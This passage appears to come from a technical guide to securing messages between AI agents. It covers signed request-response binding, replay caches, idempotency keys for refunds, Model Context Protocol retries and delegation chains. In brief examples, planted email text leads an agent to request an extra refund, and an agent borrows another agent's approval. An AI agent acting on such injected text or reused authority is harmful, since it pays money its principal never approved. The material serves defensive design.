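The simplest method is to put the nonce inside the request and have the service sign the result together with a digest of the whole request. The agent then checks the signature, finds the open request with that nonce, and compares the digest with one computed from its own copy. If they match, it closes the request and uses the result. At that point the agent and the service agree, in Lowe's sense, on the request, the result and the exchange they belong to.

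RFC 9421 supports this for web requests through a flag called `req`. The server lists the parts of the exchange that its signature covers and uses the flag to mark those that come from the request. In the standard's example, the server answers a POST request with "503 Service Unavailable". It signs the status, content type and content digest of its response, along with the method, host, path and content digest of the request. It leaves out the query parameters because they don't matter to this application. The response doesn't repeat the signed request values, so the client has to keep the original request to check the signature.

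The server's signature can cover only what the client sent, so if the client omits a content digest, the server has no digest of the request's body to sign. If the release agent then sends every test request to the same path and names the branch only in the body, a reply about one branch would also fit a request about another. The client also has to check that the digest matches the actual content, because the signature protects only the digest field. The parts covered in the standard's example include nothing unique to one request, so the reply to one of two identical POST requests would still verify as a reply to the other. Putting a nonce in the body fixes this because it changes the content digest.

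An earlier draft of the standard suggested that if the client has signed its request, the server's signature could cover just the client's signature in place of everything the client signed. This turned out to be unsafe. Jackson (2023), in *Request-Response Binding Issues in httpbis-message-signatures-15*, pointed out that the usual security definitions for signatures assume an honest signer. With some signature methods, an attacker who has seen a signature can construct a new public key under which the same signature is valid for a different message. If the attacker can register that key, a response to "Hello, World" appears to answer the attacker's "Goodbye, World".

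Jackson proposed that the response signature should cover every signed part of the request directly. The published RFC recommends this for replies to signed requests, and it advises against signing a signature.

### How large the record has to be

A receiver that relies on sender nonces keeps a *replay cache*, a record of the nonces it has already accepted. It doesn't have to keep them forever. Under the acceptance rule from the previous section, a receiver can first accept a message stamped t at t − δ, and last accept it at t + W. After that the timestamp alone stops a repeat. A nonce therefore has to stay in the cache for at most W + δ after first receipt. If r messages arrive per second, the cache holds at most

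r × (W + δ)

entries. At 100 messages a second, with W = 300 seconds and δ = 30 seconds, that is 100 × 330 = 33,000. With 16 bytes for each nonce and 8 for its timestamp, the entries take up less than a megabyte. The cache reaches the full 33,000 only if every sender's clock is 30 seconds fast. With accurate clocks and immediate delivery, 30,000 entries are enough.

A receiver that deletes each nonce W seconds after the message arrives can delete it too early if the sender's clock is fast. Suppose W is 300 and a message stamped 12:00:30 arrives at 12:00:00. The receiver deletes the nonce at 12:05:00 but accepts the timestamp until 12:05:30, so a carrier has 30 seconds to replay the message. The receiver can avoid this by storing the message's timestamp t with the nonce and deleting the entry only after t + W.

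The cache grows with the window. The three-day window that would have let Friday's request through on Monday needs about 26 million entries at the same rate, or roughly 620 megabytes. That much storage is manageable, but the receiver must not lose any of those three days of records.

If nonces are too short, the receiver will mistake some legitimate messages for replays. For example, if senders choose 32-bit nonces at random and the receiver compares each one with 33,000 cached nonces from all senders, a new message has a 33,000 in 4.3 billion chance of matching one. At 100 messages a second, the receiver would refuse about 66 legitimate messages a day. With 128-bit nonces, this practically never happens.

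### How the record fails

Suppose two copies of a message reach the receiver two milliseconds apart, and two threads handle them. The first thread looks up the nonce and finds nothing. Before the first thread stores the nonce, the second looks it up and also finds nothing. Both store it, and the program issues the refund twice. An attacker can provoke this by sending many copies at once.

The remedy is to check for the nonce and store it in one *atomic* step, which no other thread can interrupt. The step stores the nonce only if it is not already there, and the thread goes ahead only if its nonce was stored. A database can do this with a column that rejects duplicate values. The receiver must check the signature first, or an attacker could use forged messages to fill the cache or use up the nonce of a genuine message that is still on its way. If the receiver crashes after storing the nonce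 but before acting, the action is lost. The next section discusses this problem with idempotency keys.

Many services spread messages among several copies of the same program, called replicas. If each replica has its own cache, each may accept the same message once. The replicas need one shared cache, or a rule that sends all messages from a given sender to the same replica. Ghosh's implementation of Proof-Carrying Messages keeps its replay state inside each process, so its operators have to route messages by sender. With a shared cache, operators must decide what the replicas do when the cache is unreachable. If the replicas carry on without it, an attacker who can take the cache offline can replay messages.

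A restart empties any cache that exists only in memory. In Ghosh's benchmark, a modelled receiver with such a cache accepted all ten replays sent after a restart. To prevent this, the receiver can write each nonce to disk before acting on the message, or it can refuse all messages for W + δ after starting, because by then every message it accepted before the restart is too old.

Restoring a saved copy of an agent is harder to detect than a restart. An operator who restores Friday's copy also restores Friday's cache, which looks complete but lacks the nonces the agent has accepted since then.

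A cache can also run out of space. Suppose it has room for 10,000 entries and 100 messages arrive each second. If it drops the oldest entry to make room, it covers only the last 100 seconds, and a carrier can replay any message between 100 and 300 seconds old. If it refuses new messages while full, one busy sender can block all the others. Giving each sender a separate allowance confines the damage to that sender, but the receiver still has to choose between dropping entries and refusing messages when an allowance fills up.

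### The replay rules of Proof-Carrying Messages

In Ghosh's protocol, published in October 2026, the choice is always refusal. The receiver's state contains a window length of 300 seconds, a capacity of 4,096 entries per sender, and the time the state was created. For each sender, it also contains a list of accepted nonces with their timestamps and a *floor*. The receiver refuses any message from that sender with a timestamp at or before the floor.

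A sender is a combination of a signing key and an agent name. Two signing services may each have an agent with the same name, and one agent shouldn't be able to use up the other's nonces.

After checking the signature and the addressee, the receiver goes through these steps:

1. It refuses a timestamp that is not a real time, such as one in month 13.
2. It refuses the message if its timestamp is more than 300 seconds from the receiver's clock in either direction, or earlier than the creation of the state.
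3. It refuses the message if its timestamp is at or before the sender's floor.
4. It refuses the message if the nonce is already in the sender's list.
5. Otherwise it adds the nonce and the timestamp to the end of the list and removes expired entries from the front.
6. If the list is still longer than 4,096, it removes the first entry and raises the floor to that entry's timestamp, unless the floor is already higher.

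A receiver doesn't add a message to the list of messages already seen if it doesn't know the request format, because it may want to accept the message once it has the right format description. It does add a message that fails because of its permissions, since that message would fail again anyway.

The table shows the effect with a capacity of three instead of 4,096. The receiver's state began at 12:00:00, and all the messages come from one sender.

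| Arrival | Message | Decision | Floor afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00:11 | A, stamped 12:00:10 | Accept | None |
| 12:00:15 | C, stamped 12:00:14 | Accept | None |
| 12:00:17 | D, stamped 12:00:16 | Accept | None |
| 12:00:19 | E, stamped 12:00:18 | Accept, and drop A | 12:00:10 |
| 12:00:21 | F, stamped 12:00:20 | Accept, and drop C | 12:00:14 |
| 12:00:25 | A again | Refuse | 12:00:14 |
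| 12:00:26 | B, stamped 12:00:12, late from a queue | Refuse | 12:00:14 |

By 12:00:25 the receiver no longer has A's nonce, so it can't use its list to tell the repeated A from a new message. The floor blocks the repeated A, but it also blocks B, a legitimate message only 14 seconds old that the receiver has never seen. B's sender has to ask for a new signature.

At full capacity and with accurate clocks, the floor moves only when a sender sends more than about 13.7 messages a second (4,096 divided by 300). At 100 messages a second, the list covers the last 41 seconds, and the receiver refuses any message that takes longer to arrive.

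Correcting a fast clock can be more disruptive. If the signing service's clock is four minutes fast and one agent sends 100 messages a second, the floor follows 41 seconds behind the newest timestamp, more than three minutes ahead of the true time. When an administrator corrects the clock, the receiver refuses every message from that agent until the true time catches up with the floor.

The restart rule works the same way. If the receiver starts with an empty state at 12:00:00, it refuses a message signed at 11:59:59, even if the message is new. Ghosh proves that a receiver accepts each message at most once, including across restarts, provided that replicas share their state and no message's timestamp is ahead of the receiver's clock when it first arrives.

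A receiver that refuses messages stamped before its last restart can still accept a replay if the signer's clock is fast. Suppose the clock is two minutes fast, and at 11:58:00 the receiver accepts a message stamped 12:00:00. The receiver restarts at 11:59:00 and loses its list of messages already seen. When a carrier presents the message again at 11:59:30, its timestamp is within the window and later than the restart, so the receiver accepts it. To prevent this, the receiver could add the largest clock skew it expects to the time it created its new list, and refuse anything stamped earlier than the sum. Honest senders would then have to wait a little longer after each restart before the receiver accepted their messages.

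The proof also requires the receiver's clock to run forwards. If somebody sets it back after the receiver has removed expired entries, the timestamps of the messages recorded in those entries become acceptable again. Restoring an old copy of the state is just as unsafe, because it also restores the old creation time.

### Sequence numbers, sliding windows and epochs

A sender can also number its messages 1, 2, 3 and so on. The receiver stores the highest number it has accepted from that sender and refuses any message whose number isn't higher. It needs no clock and stores only one number per sender instead of thousands of nonces. Unlike random nonces, sequence numbers also let the receiver detect a missing message, such as 57 when 58 arrives straight after 56.

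The strict rule causes trouble when messages overtake one another. If 58 arrives before 57, the receiver refuses 57 for good. A *sliding window* tolerates some disorder. The receiver stores the highest accepted number H and one bit for each of the last w numbers, which shows whether it has accepted that number. It handles a message numbered n like this:

- If n > H, it accepts the message and moves the window up.
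- If H − w < n ≤ H, it accepts the message only if the bit for n is not set, and then sets the bit.
- If n ≤ H − w, it refuses the message.

With w = 64 and H = 200, the window covers 137 to 200. The receiver accepts message 150 once if it arrives late, but refuses message 136 even if that message is new. The Encapsulating Security Payload, the packet protection from the first section, uses this method, usually with a default window of 64. Ghosh's protocol makes a similar compromise with timestamps. Its receiver remembers recent messages individually and refuses everything older than the floor.

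The service assigns the number when it signs the result, so a slow tool call doesn't upset the numbering, but a long delay in a queue does. Running the signing service on several machines with the same key also upsets it, because the machines have to share a counter. If a signer loses its counter and starts again at 1, the receiver refuses everything until the numbers pass H, the highest number it has accepted. The receiver also can't delete H after five minutes, as it can a nonce.

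Sequence numbers don't prove that a message is recent. If the "passed" result from 09:00 is number 57, the carrier can withhold it and everything after it, then deliver it at 15:00, and the agent will accept it as the next number in order.

*Epoch identifiers* let a receiver tell roughly how recent a message is without synchronized clocks. RFC 9334, the IETF's architecture for remote attestation, names them as an alternative to nonces and timestamps. A distributor that both sides trust sends a new identifier at intervals, and signers include the latest one in their messages. The receiver accepts the current identifier and usually the previous one, because a message may be in transit when the identifier changes. If it accepts both and the identifier changes every ten minutes, an accepted message can be almost twenty minutes old.

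An epoch identifier is in effect a challenge that many receivers share. If a thousand agents request the same test result, the service can sign it once per epoch instead of answering a thousand separate challenges. However, the identifier doesn't tie the result to any particular request, and a carrier can repeat a message within the epoch unless the receiver also keeps a replay cache. A carrier can also keep a receiver in an old epoch by withholding new identifiers. The receiver can detect this by using its own clock to check whether new identifiers arrive on schedule.

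### A nonce that nobody compared

All these methods depend on the receiver making the comparison. Sokolov (2026), in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, found a verifier that didn't make it. Sokolov was using Project Veraison, an open-source reference implementation of a verifier for RFC 9334, to check records of AI agents' actions. The evidence came from a software emulation of a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores measurements of a computer's software and signs them in a statement called a *quote*.

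In a standard challenge-response protocol, Veraison issued a new nonce for each session, and the TPM included it in the signed quote. Veraison's tpm-enacttrust scheme, which evaluates this type of evidence, then checked the signature and compared the measurements with the expected values, but it never read the nonce. A quote captured in one session therefore received the verdict "affirming" in any later session, as long as the key and the expected values stayed the same, even if the computer's software had since changed.

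The omission was not visible in Veraison's signed verdict. The verdict's `eat_nonce` field held the right nonce for the session, but the surrounding framework had copied that value from its own records, not from the quote. Anyone who checked the verdict would have found the correct nonce even if the quote had been replayed.

Sokolov then read the source code of the other schemes. The three for evidence from processor platforms (psa-iot, arm-cca and sevsnp) compare the nonce with the session's. A second TPM scheme, parsec-tpm, omits this comparison, as tpm-enacttrust does, although Sokolov found this only by reading the code and didn't run an attack. The framework leaves the comparison to each scheme.

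The repair adds one line that makes the quote's nonce available to Veraison's policy rules and a short rule that changes the verdict to "contraindicated" if that nonce differs from the session's. Sokolov submitted the same quote, byte for byte, to the repaired verifier twice. The verdict was "affirming" in the quote's own session and "contraindicated" in a new one.

The rule also has to convert the nonce between two text encodings that differ in two of their 64 characters. With the 32-byte nonces in Sokolov's tests, comparing the texts directly would have rejected about three in four genuine quotes.

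Sokolov reported the gap to the project on 28 June 2026. On 10 July, a contributor opened a change that makes the nonce available and adds replay tests, and a maintainer approved it. The change doesn't include the policy rule that makes the comparison, so an operator still needs to add one.

Ordinary tests don't catch this kind of mistake, because a new quote passes whether or not the verifier checks the nonce. RFC 9421 warns of a similar problem with signatures and advises developers to test with invalid ones as well as valid ones. The equivalent test for a challenge is to submit a valid reply from one session unchanged in another and confirm that the verifier rejects it.

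## Retries, duplicate actions and idempotency keys

Suppose agent B pays the $120 refund on order 81 and sends agent A a confirmation, but the connection breaks before it arrives. If the connection had broken before the request reached B, the customer would not have been refunded. Agent A receives no reply in either case. *Why MCP actions aren’t as safe as you think*, a talk by Munjal, an engineer at the online marketplace Groupon, advises developers to treat a timeout as an unknown outcome, not a failure.

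### At most once or at least once

Agent A can follow one of two simple policies. With *at-most-once delivery*, it sends the request once and never repeats it, so the customer gets $120 or nothing. With *at-least-once delivery*, it repeats the request until it gets an answer, so the customer gets the money, possibly several times. Extra acknowledgements don't remove this choice, because the network can lose the last one too.

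Suppose the network loses 1% of requests and 1% of replies at random. Out of 10,000 requests, 100 never reach B. B pays the other 9,900, and 99 of its confirmations disappear. Agent A therefore hears nothing in 199 cases, and in 99 of them the customer already has the money. If A repeats each request until it gets an answer, and B treats every request as new, the average number of payments per refund is

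1 / (1 − q)

where q is the share of replies that the network loses. Lost requests don't appear in the formula because they never lead to a payment. With q = 0.01, B makes about 101 extra payments, or $12,120.

A slow reply is worse than a lost one. If B takes 40 seconds to answer and A waits only 30, A misses every answer and each retry makes another payment.

B's replay cache doesn't prevent a second payment. When A retries, it signs a new message with the current time and a new nonce. The signature is valid, the message is seconds old, B has no record of the nonce, and $120 is within Alice's limit of $200, so B pays again. A carrier that can't sign anything can deliberately cause this by discarding B's replies, because A then signs the next request itself.

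Agent A could instead resend the identical message with the same nonce. B would find the nonce in its cache and refuse the message, which prevents a second payment, but A would learn only that B had already received it. If B had crashed after storing the nonce but before paying, the refund would be lost.

A nonce identifies one message, but B needs an identifier for the intended action, which an *idempotency key* provides. An operation is *idempotent* if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent, but turning it up by one degree is not. If every request for the same refund carries the same key, B can treat them as one request.

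### How the key works

Jena and Dalal (2025), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, described the method in a draft for the IETF, the body that publishes internet standards. The draft expired in April 2026 without becoming a standard, but it lists many payment companies that already use such keys, and it credits the documentation of two of them, PayPal and Stripe, as its inspiration. For the refund, the procedure goes like this:

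1. Agent A creates a key K, usually a long random identifier, when it decides to make the refund. It saves K to disk with the order, the amount and the time, before the first attempt.
2. It signs the request, including K, and sends it.
3. B checks the signature and computes a *fingerprint* of the request, for example a digest of the order number and the amount.
4. B looks up K. If it has no record of K, it carries out the refund and saves K, the fingerprint and the result in a single database transaction, so that either all of it takes effect or none of it does. Then it replies.
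5. If B has K with the same fingerprint and a finished result, it returns that result and pays nothing. If the first attempt is still running, it answers with the HTTP error 409, and A waits before trying again.
6. If B has K with a different fingerprint, it answers with the error 422, because one key can't stand for two different refunds.
7. If A gets no answer, it returns to step 2 with the same K. B deletes K after a period that it has published.

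| Time | Event | Without a key | With key K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:40:00 | A asks for a refund of $120, with nonce 1 | B pays $120 | B pays $120 and saves K with the result |
| 14:40:02 | The connection breaks | A has no answer | A has no answer |
| 14:40:32 | A asks again, with nonce 2 | B pays another $120 | B finds K and returns the saved result |
| | Total paid | $240 | $120 |

If the first request had never arrived, B would have found no record of K at 14:40:32 and paid for the first time. Agent A follows the same rule either way, so it doesn't have to find out what went wrong.

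The single transaction in step 4 is essential. If B pays first and saves K afterwards, a crash between the two leaves a payment with no record, and the retry pays again. If B first saves K as finished, a crash before the payment leaves a record with no payment. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* notes that if a server fails partway through an operation and its database undoes the first attempt, the server can safely repeat the whole operation. Otherwise the server has to work out how far it got and continue from there.

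A database can undo its own entries but not a payment that B has asked a bank to make. B can instead save an instruction, "pay $120 with bank key K2", in the same transaction as K, adding it to a list that developers call an *outbox*. A separate program then reads the instruction and sends it to the bank, using K2 on every attempt. This prevents duplicate payments only if the bank also accepts idempotency keys. If it doesn't, B has to check whether the payment exists before trying again.

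Emails and notifications also belong in the outbox. Munjal describes an agent that made the same supposedly safe ticket update three times during a troubled software release. The ticket ended up correct, but the people following it got three emails, and the deadline clock restarted twice.

### Keys on signed requests

Signatures add some complications that ordinary payment interfaces don't have.

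The signature has to cover the key. If A's signature leaves out the header that holds K, a carrier can wait for A's honest retry and replace K with another value. The signature is still valid, the nonce and timestamp are new, and B finds no record of the new value, so it pays again.

The fingerprint must leave out anything that changes between attempts, such as the nonce and the timestamp. Jena and Dalal allow a checksum of the whole request body or of selected parts. If the body contains a nonce, a checksum of the whole body would differ on every retry, so B would reject each one with a 422.

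B also can't reuse the signed reply from the first attempt, because that signature covers the first request's nonce and A would reject it as an answer to the second. B should save the result and sign it again for each retry, with the original payment time in the signed text.

Finally, B should look up K before it checks whether Alice's approval is still valid. Suppose A sends the request at 14:58, B pays, and the reply is lost. A retries at 15:02, two minutes after the approval expired. If B checks the approval first, it refuses, A reports that the refund failed, and Alice may approve another one. If B looks up K first, A learns that the refund was already paid. B still has to check who is asking before it returns the saved result, which may be confidential.

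### Retries that don't look like retries

This assumes that the caller keeps K and reuses it, which a language model can't be relied on to do. It may never receive the key in its context, or it may write a new one when it retries. Munjal warns that models also rephrase their arguments. The first call might give the reason for the refund as "damaged item" and the second "item arrived damaged". B refuses the second call if it carries the same K and B keeps a fingerprint of the whole request, but pays twice if K is new.

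The software around the model should therefore create and store the key, and the fingerprint should cover only the order, the amount and the currency. B then ignores the new wording and returns the result of the first request. This is harmless for a refund but could be wrong for an email, whose wording matters.

The software still has to decide whether a second call from the model is a retry or a new refund. A key calculated from the arguments isn't enough to tell them apart. If a customer returns two identical $60 items on separate days, the two requests are the same and B would pay only one refund. Using Alice's approval number as the key also fails, because her $200 limit may cover more than one refund. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* suggests deriving a key from an object that already exists, such as a shopping cart. For refunds, the software could use the number of the individual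 return.

Several layers of software may each retry on their own. If the model, a workflow program and a payment library each try a refund up to three times, they can send up to 27 requests. Stripe's libraries can create a key automatically, but it covers only the retries within one call to the library. The library could receive nine calls and create nine keys, so the customer could get nine refunds. Stripe tells developers whose programs retry across separate calls or restarts to save their own key and supply it every time. Munjal recommends making one layer responsible for retries and having the others report failures without trying again.

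Two agents may also request the same action. A support agent and a returns agent both read the customer's complaint, and each requests a refund with its own random key, so B pays twice. If B adds up all payments under Alice's approval, it will refuse the second $120 because the total would exceed $200, but it will allow two payments of $60.

Deriving the key from the return number gives both agents the same K, but B may still treat their requests as separate. Jena and Dalal recommend looking up each key together with something that identifies the client, so nobody can fetch another client's results by guessing a key. Two agents with separate credentials would then have separate records for the same K. Stripe's newer interface recognises a repeated key across a whole account, so the shop's agents can share a key there. It is safer for B to enforce one refund per return number in its own database,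 because that rule doesn't depend on the key and doesn't expire.

### Retries after the key has expired

Servers keep idempotency keys for a limited time. Suppose A requests the refund at 17:50 on Friday, the reply is lost, and an operator pauses the agent over the weekend. At 09:00 on Monday, 63 hours later, A resumes and sends the request again with the same K. The result depends on how long the payment company keeps keys. The table lists retention periods from Nuvei's *Idempotency support*, the subscription billing company Chargebee, and Stripe's *API v2 overview*, which compares Stripe's older and newer interfaces.

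| Service | How long it recognises a key | Effect of the Monday retry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuvei | 15 minutes | Starts a new operation |
| Chargebee | 30 minutes | Starts a new operation |
| Stripe, version 1 | At least 24 hours | May start a new operation |
| Stripe, version 2 | 30 days | Doesn't repeat a successful operation |

The server can't detect from the request that the refund is a duplicate, because Agent A signed the request again on Monday, giving it a recent timestamp and a new nonce. The server has also deleted the only evidence that the refund already happened.

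This is why A saves the time of the first attempt with the key. If the server keeps keys for R hours and the first attempt was at t₁, A should retry only while

now − t₁ < R − m

where m is a margin for slow connections and clock skew. With R = 24 hours and m = 10 minutes, the last safe retry on Saturday is just before 17:40. After that, Stripe advises against retrying with either the old key or a new one. The developer should look up the object, check the request log and read the notifications that Stripe sends about completed operations, and contact support before repeating anything if that doesn't settle it. Stripe also recommends attaching a local identifier, such as the return number, to each new object, which makes this search much easier.

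Jena and Dalal allow the server to require keys that contain a time. B could then refuse any key older than its oldest record, just as a timestamp lets a receiver discard old nonces. A would have to search for the payment after a refusal, but treating the old key as new would cost the shop $120.

### A saved result can be out of date

Suppose B answers the first request with "refund accepted, payment pending" and the reply is lost. An hour later the bank rejects the payment because the customer has closed the account. A then retries with K and receives the original answer. The idempotency key has prevented a second refund, but the answer is stale. B's new signature covers the new nonce, so the reply passes A's checks for recency and binding.

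When a request repeats an idempotency key, version 1 of Stripe's API returns the saved response from the first request, even if it was an error. Version 2 tries again if the first request failed. If the first request succeeded, version 2 makes no further changes and returns an updated response.

The saved errors in version 1 can mislead an agent. A 500 status means that something went wrong on Stripe's side, and the refund may or may not have happened. Stripe saves that response, so an agent that retries with the same key gets the same 500 for as long as Stripe keeps it, even if Stripe has since repaired the operation. An agent that retries with a new key may issue the refund twice, so it has to look up the refund instead.

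Some services add a label when they return a saved response to a repeated request. Stripe uses the header `Idempotent-Replayed: true`, and Chargebee has a similar one. An agent that sees this label should treat the response as a record of what the first request did, and query the current status separately. The query is safe to repeat because it changes nothing. A service that signs its responses should include the label in the signature. Otherwise, an intermediary could remove it unnoticed.

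### Retries in the Model Context Protocol

The 28 July 2026 release of the Model Context Protocol, the tool-calling standard from the first section, made lost replies harder to recover. A server can send its answer over a stream that stays open while the tool runs. In earlier versions, the server could number the messages in that stream, and a client that lost the connection could ask for the ones it had missed. The July release removed this redelivery, according to the project's changelog. If the stream breaks, the request is now lost, and the client must send it again as a new request with a new identifier.

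The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), which covers web connections, also requires the server to treat a closed stream as a cancellation. The server should stop work as soon as practical and must not send anything more for that request. But the protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) acknowledges that the work may have finished before the cancellation arrives. If B has already paid when the connection fails, it must not send the confirmation. The same applies when a client times out, because the client signals a timeout by closing the stream.

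The retry has a new request identifier, so the easiest fix, using that identifier as the idempotency key, doesn't work. The server would treat the retry as an unrelated request.

A tool's description can include `idempotentHint`, a setting that is false by default and, when true, indicates that calling the tool again with the same arguments has no additional effect. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, a client can then conclude that the tool is "Safe to retry on failure". But clients must not rely on this hint unless they trust the server. Munjal describes a tool called `ensure_user` that looked harmless but replaced the user's access key on every call, so three retries locked out three connected systems.

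The instruction to resend a lost request also applies to tools without the hint. A cautious client can repeat a lost weather query immediately, but after a lost refund request it should first check whether the payment went through.

Some calls now involve a second request even when nothing fails. A tool that needs more information, such as a confirmation from the user, returns a list of questions, and the client sends the original call again with the answers. TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask* points out that the second request is a retry, and cites US National Security Agency guidance that the protocol doesn't directly enforce idempotency. A server that reserves money before asking its question could reserve it twice.

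Tool developers can work around the missing key by adding one to a tool's ordinary arguments. The client software should fill it in, for the reasons given above. Developers can also split the action in two, as the shopping-cart example in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* does. One tool creates a draft refund and returns its number, and a second tool takes that number and pays the draft at most once. If the reply with the draft number is lost, the agent creates another draft, and the unused one does no harm. If the payment reply is lost, the agent repeats the call with the same number, which the model only has to copy from its context. The model could still start again with a new draft after a lost payment reply, so the server also needs its rule of one refund per return.

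The protocol's Tasks extension, for long-running work, helps only partly. The server returns a task identifier, which the client can use to check progress as often as it likes. But if that reply is lost, the client can't look up the identifier, because the July release removed the method for listing tasks.

Developers have asked for a standard key. MarlzRana (2026) proposed an `idempotencyKey` field for tool calls, and an option to retry with the same key after a timeout, in *wip*, a work-in-progress change to the protocol's Python software kit. A maintainer closed the proposal, pull request 2338, on 24 March 2026, the day it was opened, because the kit can't add fields that aren't in the specification. The maintainer said the project had put off idempotency keys during its work on Tasks and assigned them to the transports working group, which had not yet filed a proposal.

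The field would have solved only part of the problem. In the accompanying *MCP Idempotency Demo*, the client software automatically creates a key for each tool call. This protects against duplicate actions when the software retries a call, but if the model receives a timeout error and calls the tool again, the software creates a new key unless the developer has arranged otherwise.

In late November 2026, no accepted or final proposal in the Model Context Protocol index defined an idempotency key. The project plans its next release for 30 March 2027, and its blog sets the deadline for finished proposals two and a half months earlier, so a proposal for one would have to be final by mid-January to be included.

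## Delegation messages that outlive the authority behind them

An idempotency key helps agent B pay a refund only once, but it doesn't show whether Alice still wants B to pay it. To determine that, B relies on the delegation message that gave agent A its permission, and that message can remain usable after Alice's reason for sending it no longer applies.

*SentinelAgent* (2026), a security design for government systems made up of several agents, defines a delegation message as

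τ = (id, src, dst, σ, ι, π, h, t_exp, sig)

Here src grants the permission to dst. The set σ holds the permitted actions, ι the purpose (in words and as a numerical vector), and π the policy rules that apply. The digest h identifies the earlier message that gave src its authority, t_exp is the expiry time, and sig is the signature. Only t_exp concerns time, and no field limits how often dst may use the permission.

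Suppose Alice allows agent A to request refunds of up to $200 on order 81 until 15:00. Several things can go wrong before then:

- At 14:05, A gets a $120 refund for a lamp that never arrived. At 14:40, planted text in an email leads A to request another $120 for a different item on the same order. The second request has its own nonce and idempotency key, and it falls within Alice's limits. B's replay cache records messages, not uses of an approval, so B pays.
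- Another agent finds a copy of the approval in a shared memory store and attaches it to its own request. If B checks only the signature on the approval, the other agent gets the money.
- At 14:15 the customer finds the lamp, and Alice no longer wants to refund it. The approval hasn't expired, and A is the right agent. Only currency fails.

Ghosh's protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages, stops the borrowed approval because the sender must be the agent that the approval names, and the signing service signs only in the calling agent's own name. It limits the amount of each request but not the total, so the second refund needs a different remedy. Ghosh suggests limiting the approval to a value unique to the request, such as a request number. B would also have to remember which numbers it has handled. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) instead issues a single-use token for each approved action, and the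 service refuses the token if anyone presents it twice.

The *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* covers replay between agents under ASI07, "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication". OWASP (2025), a non-profit security organisation, compiled this list of the main risks for AI agents with more than 100 experts. According to *OWASP ASI07*, a summary by the security company PointGuard AI, one pattern under this entry is that old delegation messages restore access that their originator no longer holds. Palo Alto Networks traces such attacks to missing encryption, authentication or checks on meaning. Aikido, another security company, recommends encrypted connections on which both ends prove their identity, signed messages, authenticated discovery of other agents and protection against replay. These measures would stop a second copy of a request, but not the first use of a permission that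 Alice has withdrawn.

### Chains of delegation

Agent A may pass part of its permission to agent C, which may pass part of that to agent D. Each delegation message is a link in a chain that starts with Alice. Each link must usually contain a digest of its parent, grant no more permission than its parent, and expire no later than its parent.

| Link | From and to | Signed | Refund limit on order 81 | Expires |
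|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice to A | 14:00 | $200 | 15:00 |
| 2 | A to C | 14:10 | $150 | 14:45 |
| 3 | C to D | 14:20 | $120 | 14:30 |

At 14:25, D asks B for a refund of $120 and attaches all three links. B checks the signatures, compares each digest with the link before it, and confirms that the recipient of each link issued the next one and that D sent the request. It then checks the limits and times. Because expiry times can only move earlier along the chain, D's permission ends at 14:30. D can get a new link from C until 14:45, and A can delegate to someone else until 15:00, after which only Alice can extend the work.

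If C had made D's link expire at 14:50, B would refuse the chain even at 14:25, when every link is still in date, because link 3 would outlast link 2. The digest stops someone from combining links from different chains. Suppose A also holds an approval from Bob for order 90 and has passed it to C. Without digests, someone could put Alice's approval above the link A issued under Bob's, because A appears in both.

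Ghosh's receiver applies the narrowing rule strictly, treating a child grant as wider if it omits any of its parent's limits, even if it tightens another. If the parent requires the order number to equal 81, a child that requires it to be at least 81 and at most 81 also fails, although the two conditions are equivalent. This simple comparison rejects some legitimate grants, but it lets independently written programs produce the same result.

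Some designs also limit the length of the delegation chain. *AIP* (2026), an identity protocol for agents, allows three delegations by default and requires each one to include a reason that auditors can review later. An agent that starts a short-lived helper also gives it a new key and a permission that typically lasts minutes.

In Ghosh's benchmark, the receiver accepted none of the 90 false claims of authority, including ten requests based on expired grants. It also rejected eleven grants that Ghosh signed with the real key to imitate a faulty signing service, because it rechecks the whole chain. None of the benchmark's cases involves a person withdrawing an approval. If Alice changes her mind at 14:15, C can still issue D's link at 14:20, and all three links pass. The expiry times only stop anyone from starting a new request under her approval after 15:00.

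### Expiry at signing or at the time of action

Section 2 compared an approval's expiry with the receiver's current time. Ghosh compares it with the time t at which the signing service signed the request. For a chain with expiry times e₁ to eₙ, the condition is

t ≤ eᵢ for every link i

The two tests give different results when a permission expires while a request is in transit. Suppose D's permission ends at 14:30:00, the service signs D's request at 14:29:50, and B receives it at 14:33. The request is valid if B checks the permission against the signing time, but three minutes late if B checks it against the current time.

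Ghosh chose signing time so that audits can be repeated. An auditor who examines the request in March gets the same answer as B did, using only the message and the keys. If checks used the current time instead, every old request would appear to lack permission, and two replicas that read the same request just before and just after 14:30 would disagree.

But t and the expiry times never change, so a request that passes this test once will pass it forever. Somebody could copy D's request and present it to B a week later, and its permission would still be in order. A receiver that acts on requests therefore also needs the replay state described in Section 3. Since B refuses requests more than W seconds old, it can act no later than

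now ≤ t + W ≤ eₙ + W

if the clocks agree. With W = 300 seconds, D's request works until 14:34:50, nearly five minutes after the permission ends. A program that checks messages without replay state, such as Ghosh's command-line verifier, lists replay among the checks it skipped, and no receiver may act on such a result.

The signing service sets t, so D can't backdate a request. If agents set t from their own clocks, D could write 14:29 on a request it made at 14:33, and B would accept it.

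For a payment, there is a good case for also checking the current time immediately before paying, because Alice probably meant her deadline to limit when the payment is made, not when it is requested. B can log the time of that check so that an auditor can repeat it. The auditor then has to trust B's log, whereas Ghosh's auditor needs no information from B. Honest requests that a queue delays past the deadline would also fail, and D would have to ask for permission again.

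Ghosh's protocol has no way to revoke a grant, so the signing service limits root grants, which come directly from a person, to 24 hours. Receivers don't check this limit, so someone who steals the service's key can sign a root grant with any expiry. An operator can also put an agent's session on hold, after which the service signs nothing more for it. This stops the agent's new requests within seconds, but it also stops all the agent's other work, and requests already signed remain usable for up to five minutes.

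### Work that passes from agent to agent

Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026), in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, consider agents that hand over work as well as permission. Each agent does the part of a task that it can and sends the rest to another agent of its choice, without a central coordinator. The user starts by signing a message with a unique task identifier, a deadline and a list of agents that may take part. The agent at step i then signs

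mᵢ = (ID, tᵢ, i, deadline, sender, receiver, work done, work left, allowed agents, H(mᵢ₋₁))

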